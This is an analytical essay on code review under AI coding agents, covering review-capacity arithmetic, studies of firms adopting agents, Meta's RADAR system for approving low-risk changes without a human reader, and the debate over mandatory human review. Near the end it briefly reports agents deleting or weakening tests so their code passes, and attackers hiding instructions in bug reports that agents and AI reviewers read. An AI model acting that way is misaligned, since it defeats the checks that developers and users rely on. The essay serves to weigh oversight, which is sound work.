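Now suppose the reviewer's colleagues start using coding agents. They submit 36% more changes, or about 27 a week, and each one takes 20% longer to read. Reviewing them all would take more than 16 hours without the AI review tool, and takes 11.4 hours with its 30% saving. The tool saves nearly five hours a week, but the reviewer is still further behind than before the agents and the tool arrived.

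False alarms can easily cancel the saving. At the original 30 minutes per change, the 30% saving is nine minutes. If the tool raises two false alarms on each change and each takes four and a half minutes to dismiss, capacity is back at 20 changes.

### Why a fixed saving runs out

As long as people read every change, cutting review time by a fixed percentage raises capacity only once, while the volume of code can keep growing. If each change takes 30% less time to review, reviewers can handle 43% more changes in the same hours. If volume grew by 36% a year and changes did not get longer, growth would use up that gain in about 14 months.

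The next table continues the example, with 10 hours a week and changes that take 36 minutes to review without AI.

| Changes per week | Saving needed to read them all | Share left unread with a 30% saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | 38% | 12% |
| 40 | 58% | 40% |
| 100 | 83% | 76% |
| 200 | 92% | 88% |

Growth on this scale is plausible. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that, by GitHub's own count, 110 million pull requests began with an agent's draft in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40%. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in six months.

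The saving can grow as models improve, but each doubling of capacity requires halving the human time that remains. The reviewer in the first example would go from 21 minutes per change to about 10, then to about 5. At some point, a person who spends five minutes on a change that used to take 30 is no longer reviewing it in the old sense, and *g* has become something closer to *s*.

Leaving changes unread has no such limit, but it usually saves less than the formula implies, because a company will start with the easy changes, which take little time to review. Suppose a third of changes take 10 minutes each and the rest take 40, for an average of 30. If nobody reads the easy third, people read 33% fewer changes but spend only 11% less time on review. The formula still works if *t* is the average for the changes people do read, which here rises to 40 minutes.

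### What happened when firms adopted coding agents

The best evidence on real firms comes from the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. They used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps managers track what engineering teams do. The data include code and reviews from GitHub, calendar events, and tasks from Jira, a program teams use to list work to be done. The data also show when each firm began using AI coding tools.

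Chen and Stratton estimated the tools' effects by comparing firms that adopted them at different times. Suppose one firm adopts an agent in January and a similar firm waits until July. If the first firm's pull requests rise from 100 to 140 a week by spring, while the second's rise from 100 to 110, the estimated effect is 30 extra pull requests a week. The estimate is convincing only if the two firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long legal approval, security checks and pilots took, which plausibly had little to do with firms' growth.

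The August 4, 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms up to March 2026. They updated it on November 14. The new version covers 655 firms and extends the data to August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). A German podcast episode about the paper, Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), also reports 655 firms, with 720,542 developers. The November figures in the table are from Woodruff. The August figures for review are from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, and the other August figures are from the paper.

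| Change after adopting coding agents | August version | November version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | Small, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes also nearly doubled in the August version, rising 12 percentage points from 13%. Earlier AI assistants, which mostly suggested code as people typed, had much smaller effects on the amount of code, and only their effect on commits (saved sets of code changes) was statistically significant.

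The increase in pull requests is believable. In the survey Kerner reports, half of respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools.

The effect on finished work is less settled. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%, but the November estimate was 13.7%. Newer agents may have helped firms finish more work, or the change in the sample may have shifted the result. Either way, finished work grew far less than code did. In the November figures, firms needed about 19% more pull requests for each finished task.

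To check whether the tasks had got bigger, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would take to complete each one. They found no sign that the average predicted length had changed. Jira tasks are still an imperfect measure of output, because a team that uses an agent to tidy up old code or build an internal tool may never record a task for that work.

### Longer waits and extra work

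Review time, which rose 56.1%, is the time from a pull request's submission to its approval, not the time reviewers spent working on it. According to Woodruff, code waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they started. The 58.5% figure probably includes time reviewers spent waiting for revisions.

Waits can grow much faster than workloads. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from submission to approval is

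$$\frac{\text{time spent reviewing}}{1 - \text{share of the time the reviewer is busy}}$$

If a review takes 30 minutes and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average change takes two and a half hours to get through review. If the reviewer is busy 87.5% of the time, it takes four hours. About 9% more work for the reviewer makes the average change take 60% longer.

According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton also estimated that labour spent on review rose by 43.4% after firms adopted agents, while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. If the review figure is comparable with the 35.7% increase in pull requests, human review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. Firms seem to have handled the extra code mainly by putting more hours into review, which raises *H* in the capacity formula.

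They apparently did this without hiring many more engineers. The August version found no significant effect on engineering employment, though the estimate was too noisy to rule out a moderate change. Agents freed up some of the time people had spent writing code, and they used part of that time to review code.

Firms can keep increasing review time for a while. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) gives older estimates of 3.2 hours of review a week at Google and 6.4 hours among open-source developers. A developer who spends eight hours a week on review, the middle of the range for the median respondent in the Microsoft survey, would spend about 11.5 hours after a 43.4% increase and 16.5 after another. That is a lot, but it still fits into a working week. A fifth such increase would take the developer past 40 hours.

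Review hours also have to come from people who know the code. Woodruff reports that in 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. If ten people each have 10 hours for review but only two know the payment system, payment changes get at most 20 of the 100 hours and can pile up while other reviewers have time to spare. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer, interviewed by Chen and Stratton, on whose project one senior engineer approved everything and could look at the junior's work about once a week.

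AI tools that explain unfamiliar code might also let more people review it competently. That would relieve the payment system's two experts even if it saved no time on any individual review. Most of the reviewers in the Microsoft survey who used AI already used it to understand changes, but nobody seems to have measured whether this increases the number of people who can approve them.

### Why the firm data say little about AI reviewers

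In the November version, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, and review still became the bottleneck. This doesn't show that AI review failed, because a firm counts as an adopter even if its tools look at very few changes. According to Pipeline Mag, AI tools in the August version had commented on only 10.8% of pull requests and written 23.3% of review comments, so people still did most of the reviewing.

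With so little coverage, even a good tool would have barely changed the averages. If AI cut human review time by 30% on 10.8% of pull requests, total review time would fall by about 3%, which increases of 40% or 50% would easily hide.

The main estimates also compare firms by when they adopted coding assistants and agents, not when they adopted review tools. If a firm bought a coding agent and a review bot in the same month, the estimates would combine their effects. The bots might have limited the rise in review times or added to it. The results therefore neither support nor contradict the large savings some developers report.

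AI comments may account for much of the increase in comments. Suppose 100 pull requests had 100 comments before agents were introduced and 135 after. If AI tools wrote 23.3% of the 135, people wrote about 104, hardly more than before. This assumes that the count includes AI comments and that firms had few of them at the start. The doubling in requests for revision is better evidence that people were asking for more changes, since review bots usually comment without formally requesting changes.

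Researchers could estimate the effect of AI review by using the same method with the dates when firms switched on a review bot, looking only at firms where the bot then covered most pull requests. They would also need to measure human hours and escaped bugs.

### More code or worse code

Review can become a bottleneck because there is more code or because each piece needs more work. The August data suggest the second, since the average size of a pull request didn't change significantly while requests for revision nearly doubled. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts are less finished than people's were, and that adding reviewers or an AI checker "treats the volume of code, not its quality."

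The first half of that seems plausible, but the second doesn't follow. Reviewers at Microsoft ranked AI as most helpful when authors use it to review their code before asking a person to look. Doing this improves the draft and may save a round of waiting.

Reviewers may also be requesting more revisions because their companies became stricter. The junior engineer described a new rule requiring senior approval for AI-generated code, introduced after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule could increase revision requests and waiting times even if the drafts were as good as before. This account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it shows that the explanation is possible but not that it is common.

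If reviews are long because drafts are poor, better coding agents will shorten them without any change to the review process, but if rules are the cause, better agents won't help until companies trust them enough to relax those rules.

### From code written to software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between coding and output in very different data. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's internal records and public traces to determine when each one started using AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

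The table uses figures from the May 2026 version of the paper and shows the combined effects of autocomplete tools, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A value of 2 means developers produced twice as much as they would have without the tools.

| Measure | Multiple after adoption |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
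| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Seventeen times as much code led to only 30% more releases. This slightly exaggerates the gap between the increases in code and releases, because the release figure excludes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents, which can't release software directly. Without them, developers made 2.4 times as many commits, which is still a much larger increase than the 30% in releases.

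Code review can explain only part of this drop. The multiple falls from 17.3 to 2.5 before a colleague would normally have seen the code. Much of that fall may reflect wordy code, abandoned attempts, or changes that touch many lines but accomplish little. The multiple then falls from 2.5 to 1.3 between pull requests and releases, where review matters but so do testing, design and decisions about what to ship. Many public projects also have a single developer and no reviewer.

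A 2026 blog post, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, objects to treating software as a production line, since a single commit may alter fifty files. Its author still finds the abstraction useful because it draws attention to the points where people have to coordinate or give approval. I think that's fair. The multiples show that something after the writing stage limits output, but Chen and Stratton's data are much better evidence that review is a large part of that limit.

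### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how well extra AI output can make up for scarce human effort. At 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, enough of one can largely replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, a firm trying to keep its costs down would use only about 2.5% less human effort for each unit of AI output.

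In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with effort at the current one. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.25, the output of that stage is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1 - \theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

where *θ* measures how much the stage depends on the supply of code. If 1% more code would produce 0.5% more output, *θ* is 0.5. As *A* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and only the second, which depends on human effort, remains. The values of *θ* in this table are illustrative.

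| Amount of code | Extra output if *θ* = 0.5 | Extra output if *θ* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles | 21% | 68% |
| Rises tenfold | 26% | 115% |
| Rises without limit | 26% | 115% |

Going from ten times as much code to an infinite amount adds almost nothing. The same is true in the capacity formula when people read every change, although that formula is stricter because unread code counts as worthless. An elasticity of 0.25 allows a little substitution. For example, a reviewer who receives more proposals than they can read might pick the best ones.

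The model also implies that an improvement at a late stage raises final output by more than an equally large improvement at an early stage, because fewer human bottlenecks follow it. A tool that helped people properly review twice as many changes could therefore be worth more than one that doubled the amount of code. Demirer and colleagues represent human review of AI output with a single number, the amount of output a person can review per unit of effort. Better drafts and better review tools both raise this number. If it became infinite, AI output would need no human review and the stage would be fully automated.

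The estimate of 0.25 describes the tools and working habits of 2022 to 2026. It isn't specific to review, because it comes from how gains shrank across all the stages. To work out how gains pass through the stages, the researchers assumed that human effort at later stages stayed fixed, but the firms in Chen and Stratton's data moved people from coding to review. In this model, if code and human effort both double, output doubles too.

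Demand for new software is also a constraint, and faster review would not have raised it in the four online marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. They found that the number of new apps had grown in most of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of them.

### When slow review is a good sign

On a favourable reading of these results, reviewers are catching the problems that agents create. Two days before discussing the November paper, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to large volumes of AI code by approving it with little scrutiny, and that what they ship breaks more often. Chen and Stratton's results changed Woodruff's mind. Reviews had become slower and led to more comments, while bug reports per developer showed no significant change and may have fallen slightly. Woodruff now attributes the slowdown to reviewers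 doing their job.

Approvals took longer, reviewers requested revisions more often, and bugs did not increase, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply approving everything. Public GitHub projects seem to differ, since reviewers there approved agents' pull requests more readily as they gained experience with the agents. A company whose customers depend on its software has more reason to keep reviewing code carefully than a volunteer does.

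The bug figures are the weakest part of the argument. Finished work rose by only about 14%, so even if the new work was as buggy as the old, bug reports might have risen by too little to detect. Jira records only reported bugs, not the damage they did, and one outage can do more damage than a hundred cosmetic faults. Some bugs also take months to appear. Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on incidents, and that companies that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most.

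Unchanged bug reports could also mean that the extra rounds of review were wasted effort, because agents' code was already good enough and reviewers mostly requested changes of taste. Researchers could test this by sampling the requested revisions and checking how many fixed a real defect. If most did, the delay was useful, but if few did, companies could review less without shipping more bugs.

I think the favourable reading is probably right, because engineers under pressure to ship usually have a reason for doubling their requests for revision. But even if it is, reviewers were coping by working longer hours on reviews, and that doesn't show that AI helped them.

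### Two scenarios for 2031

Woodruff describes the simulation of the next five years that ends the November version. In the simulation, if review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These increases equal annual growth of about 10% and 35%, so by 2031 a firm in the second scenario would produce almost three times as much as one in the first.

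These results come from a model, and no firm has yet experienced the second scenario. They depend on coding continuing to speed up and on review remaining the main constraint, though another task could easily take its place. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of software development, with the rest going to review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. If review became very fast, a firm's product managers might be too slow in deciding what to build. The 341.4% is therefore better read as a measure of how much slow review could hold firms back than as a forecast.

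Woodruff worries about what managers will do with a number like that. A company can speed up review with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help people understand code. It can also let a model approve another model's work, or set a target for approval times that reviewers meet by skimming. Both approaches make approvals faster, and a manager who looks only at approval times can't tell them apart. The difference would show up later in reverted changes and incidents, but by then the company might have merged thousands more changes in the same way.

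## Meta's RADAR: approving low-risk changes without a human reader

A company can also speed up approval by leaving people out of it, and Meta now does this on a large scale. Meta (2022) described its policy as "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". Four years later, its RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) was merging changes that no reviewer had read. In the capacity formula, RADAR raises *s*, the share of changes that nobody reads.

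*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why Meta built RADAR. In one year, the average change merged by a person grew by 105.9%, measured in significant lines, and each developer produced 51% more changes a month. The paper attributes over 80% of the growth to coding agents. If both figures apply to the same developers, each one now produces about three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

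### How an AI-written change gets through

Many of the AI-written changes come from RACER, a Meta tool that gives a coding agent a preset prompt, called a runbook, for a routine job. For example, a runbook might be for deleting a function that no other code uses.

RADAR first checks the runbook's record. Over the past 60 days, the runbook must have made enough changes to judge by. Those changes must have caused no production incidents (failures serious enough to affect a live service), and people must rarely have reverted or rejected them. Each runbook also has a daily limit, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. It also excludes any with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter the company's testing systems unsupervised.

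RADAR next applies fixed rules that stop it from approving a bot's change to open-source code, to code covered by US financial-reporting law, or to code that needs additional reviews. A model then gives the change a Diff Risk Score, an estimate of how likely it is to cause an incident. A P20 threshold admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores, and P50 admits the lowest half. The threshold is usually P50 for runbooks with strong safety records and P20 for others.

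If the score is low enough, a language model reads the code. It looks for signs that the change is safe, such as that it only removes dead code, and for signs of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole. To approve the change, the model must put every part in a safe category and rate its confidence at 8 or more out of 10. A single risk signal sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues don't report how often a change turns out to be sound when the model rates its confidence at 8.

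The change must also pass automated tests and similar checks. It then waits for a set time, during which a person can reject it. This waiting period is much weaker than a review because nobody has to look at the change. If a runbook produces 2,000 changes a day, spending one minute on each would take a person 33 hours.

RADAR adjusts these checks to the source of the change:

| Source | What must qualify first | Usual risk threshold | AI reads each change |
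| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program that makes a fixed edit | The program | None | No |
| Program that uses AI to make edits | The program's configuration | P20 | Yes |
| RACER runbook | The 60-day record | P20 or P50 | Yes |
| Person | The author's role and experience | P5 | Yes |

Groups within Meta can set their own thresholds. One group has set its threshold for bots so loosely that the score filters out almost nothing, and the group relies on the AI reviewer instead.

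### How a person's change gets through

Human authors have the strictest default threshold, P5. They also need either an eligible job or more than ten merged changes in the past year, and they must be linked to an on-call rotation so that someone will respond if the code fails. One likely reason for the stricter threshold is that an engineer's next change may be nothing like the last, whereas a runbook repeats the same kind of change, so its record is a good guide to the next one.

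If a change passes the rules, the risk score and the AI review, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria and can cancel the later review if the change meets them. Authors can always wait for a human reviewer before merging.

Reviewers have less to read only when a review is cancelled. A review after merging saves the author from waiting but takes the reviewer just as long. Adams and colleagues report that 26.31% of changes passed the first step, but not how many then skipped human review entirely. A P5 threshold should admit about 5% of all changes, so either many groups have loosened it or the 26.31% excludes changes that failed earlier checks.

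### Where the risk score comes from

Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, periods such as the Black Friday weekend when it stopped most changes to avoid outages. Meta (2025) reports that during one partner event in 2024, engineers merged over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on its services. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tests similar risk prediction at Amazon's Prime Video, using only features of the code change so that the method also works for projects with no history.

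Meta's early model was a regression on about a dozen measurements, such as how many files a change touched and how well the author knew them. It couldn't read the code, so it could flag a change that only added comments because the file had a history of incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compared it with language models trained on past changes that had or hadn't caused severe incidents. The table shows how many of those incidents Meta would have caught by holding back the changes with the highest risk scores.

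| Changes held back | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the best language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The score does predict risk, but the half of changes it rated safer still caused 11–15% of the severe incidents. A P50 threshold would admit the changes that caused those incidents, and the remaining checks would have to stop them.

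### What the safety record shows

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. After Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50, the approval rate reached 60.31%. The changes RADAR reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

RADAR selects low-risk changes, so these rates should be lower. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the riskier half of changes had five to eight times the incident rate of the safer half, even though people reviewed both. RADAR's rules and AI reviewer narrow the selection further. Deleting unused code, for example, rarely takes down a service, whoever approves it. The one-fiftieth figure is good evidence that RADAR picks harmless changes, but it doesn't show whether human reviewers would have prevented some of the remaining incidents.

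Reverts are probably a better measure than incidents of how often the changes are wrong, since a mistake in unimportant code can lead to a revert without causing an incident. The revert rate fell, but much less than the incident rate, which suggests that RADAR's changes are less likely to contain mistakes and that their mistakes do far less damage.

Adams and colleagues calculate the incident and revert rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't merge. If all the failures came from the 331,720 changes it merged, and the comparison group contains only merged changes, RADAR's true incident rate is about one thirty-first of the comparison group's, and its true revert rate is just over half. If some of the failures came from changes that RADAR had passed to people, the rates partly measure human review.

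The figures also can't show that relaxing the threshold was safe, although Adams and colleagues conclude that it was, because they combine results from before and after the switch. If half the changes came before the switch, at one hundredth of the normal incident rate, and half came after, at three hundredths, the incident rate would have tripled but the combined figure would still be one fiftieth. Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier approval rate, so it's unclear how many more changes the looser threshold let through.

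Most of the record may also be recent. At its peak, RADAR reviewed more than 25,000 changes a day, and at that rate 535,000 reviews would take about three weeks. Bugs that take months to cause trouble may not have appeared yet.

According to a footnote, experts at Meta examined every incident and judged that none had been "detected by a human reviewer", which seems to mean that a reviewer would have missed them all. If so, this is useful evidence in RADAR's favour, because hindsight usually makes bugs look easier to catch. But Meta's own staff made the judgment, and Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were.

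The AI reviewer has a known weakness in security. It now includes DCR, the tool that Maddila and colleagues used as their baseline, which commented on security about a tenth as often as people did. Its job in RADAR should be easier, since it can send anything doubtful to a person. But a security hole can go unnoticed for a long time without causing an incident or a revert, so the safety record is least reassuring about security problems, which this reviewer also seems least likely to raise.

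### How much work it saves

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". This can't be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Engineering Enablement takes the figure to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%. If Adams and colleagues meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction would be about 77%.

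The median time a change spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower with RADAR. But RADAR handles simple changes, which people would probably also have approved faster than average. Adams and colleagues say their method allows for existing differences between groups, but they don't give enough detail to check it.

Neither figure measures how many hours reviewers saved. If people would have spent five minutes reviewing each of the 331,720 merged changes, RADAR saved them up to 27,600 hours. The real saving is smaller because colleagues still review some of the human-written changes after merging.

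Some of these changes also might not exist without RADAR, since Meta might never let a runbook make 2,000 small repairs a day if a person had to approve each one. Approving those repairs automatically makes the code tidier but doesn't give reviewers extra time for difficult changes. To find out how much RADAR relieved reviewers, Meta could check whether they now review a larger share of the remaining changes within 24 hours. Adams and colleagues report that this share had been falling for changes in general, but they don't report whether it recovered.

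### What a random audit would add

To measure what human reviewers would have caught, Meta could send them a random sample of the changes RADAR has approved. A program could hold back one in every 100 approved changes and give it, without mentioning the approval, to a qualified colleague, who would review it as usual and record any defects. Because the sample is random, the share of sampled changes with defects would be a fair estimate of the share among all approved changes.

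Auditing 1% of 331,720 changes would take about 3,300 reviews, or 550 hours at ten minutes each. If the audit found no serious defects, Meta could be 95% confident that reviewers would find such defects in fewer than about one in 1,100 approved changes. If it found 33, RADAR had probably merged about 3,300 serious defects that human reviewers would have stopped.

The audit would have to count defects, because incidents and reverts are too rare to show a difference without a very large sample. If RADAR's revert rate is a third of the 0.17% rate for Meta's standard changes, and human review would halve RADAR's rate, Meta would need tens of thousands of extra reviews to detect the difference.

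Meta could also sample more heavily from changes that scored between P25 and P50, to see whether the looser threshold let in more defects. Reviewers miss bugs too, so Meta could add changes with planted bugs to the sample and measure how many the reviewers catch. An audit would delay a few changes and take some reviewing time, but little compared with the reviewing time RADAR saves.

Meta has already run randomised trials of review on high-risk changes. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) describes a trial on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. For half of them, Meta added an extra reviewer and warned the author if they tried to merge without approval from that person or another recommended reviewer. Authors could instead add a plan for a safe rollback, or dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

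With the extra reviewer, the number of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, and authors abandoned 13.09% more of them. The time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%, so Meta can assign reviewers at random without slowing engineers down much. The trial measured risk scores, so it doesn't show that the extra reviewers prevented incidents. Meta could spend the time RADAR saves on extra reviews of risky changes, since an hour spent on a risky change will probably prevent more damage than an hour spent on deleted code.

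### The dispute over mandatory human review

Some companies want to go much further than Meta. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

*The End of Code Review* argues for dropping the requirement for human review. It says people can't find subtle errors in AI-written code just by reading it, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Meanwhile, the review queue grows as agents write code faster. As AI reviewers improve, they leave fewer bugs for people to find, but a person's time costs as much as ever. Eventually human review costs more than it is worth, and the paper claims this is already true of routine changes.

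The reasoning is sound, but the paper presents no new data to support its claim about routine changes. An audit like the one above could provide that evidence. Chen and Stratton found that requests for revision almost doubled after firms adopted agents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers approve nearly everything. The paper's main answer to missed bugs is to have several AI reviewers agree, but this works less well if the models make the same mistakes.

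By contrast, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, says in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that a developer should review, approve and take responsibility for every AI-assisted change, and that an AI's approval is not a substitute. Guidance from Defra, the UK's environment department, also requires human approval before code written by a model is merged, and a second reviewer for security-critical code.

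OWASP warns that agents sometimes delete or weaken tests so that their code passes, and that they change files unrelated to the task. Better automated checks could catch much of this. Deliberate attacks are harder to deal with. An attacker can hide instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a bug report, and an AI reviewer may read the same text. Meta's risk score was trained on past incidents, most of which were presumably accidents, while an attacker would try to make a harmful change look routine.

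A low incident rate is therefore weak evidence of safety against attack. RADAR limits the danger by accepting bot changes only from approved internal sources, a protection that a project taking code from strangers doesn't have. Human reviewers can miss a disguised attack too, but an attacker can't test attacks on them as easily as on a model.

Newman and colleagues list Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of the Linux operating system, among those that require human review of every change. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), which its developers chose in August 2026, sets a looser rule. It says contributors should understand, review and test AI output before they submit it, but it doesn't require a second person to check it. The developers preferred this rule to "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126, and preferred "none of the above" to a ban on AI contributions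 by 257 to 144.

Under a rule like Debian's, a Meta engineer could use RADAR for a change they had read and tested. A runbook change that nobody reads would be harder to justify. Debian allows large automated changes, but it expects contributors to discuss them first and a person to stay accountable for the process.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends matching the checks to the risk of each change, rather than applying uniform human review or uniform automation. A documentation fix might need very little checking, while a dangerous change might need tests written by a person, review by the code's owner and a gradual release.

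*The End of Code Review* would also keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about how to decide that a change is low-risk. RADAR's method seems reasonable for deleting unused code when the runbook has a clean record. RADAR can also approve changes to what a program does, and there its method is harder to defend, especially in a group where the risk score filters out almost nothing.

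### What else review provides

Even if RADAR never missed a bug, Meta would lose some of the other benefits of review. Adams and colleagues say that their analysis of how knowledge spreads currently favours automation, because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review, but they don't present the data. The claim is plausible for any single change, since a reviewer learns little from seeing a colleague delete an unused function.

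The effect could be larger over thousands of changes. Many small edits can make code unfamiliar to the people responsible for it, and an engineer responding to an alert may be the first person to read the part that failed. Developers in Newman and colleagues' study thought review still mattered for keeping a mental picture of the code. Small, safe changes are also good first reviews for new employees. If RADAR approves these, newcomers have to start with harder changes, and experienced reviewers get fewer easy reviews between difficult ones.

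A reviewer can also ask whether a change should happen at all. A runbook may correctly identify a function as unused, while a colleague knows that another team plans to use it next week. Deleting the function would pass every test and cause no incident, so it would count as a success for RADAR even though the other team would have to write the function again.

*The End of Code Review* acknowledges that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them. Both take time, so a company that adopts them should subtract those hours from the time it saves on review.

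Meta will also need a new way to notice when people stop paying attention. In 2022, it tracked how long reviewers spent looking at each change, to check that faster approvals didn't come from careless reviews. That time can now be zero, because RADAR is designed to approve some changes without human review. Meta could instead measure how long on-call engineers take to diagnose failures in code that RADAR approved, compared with similar code that a colleague reviewed.
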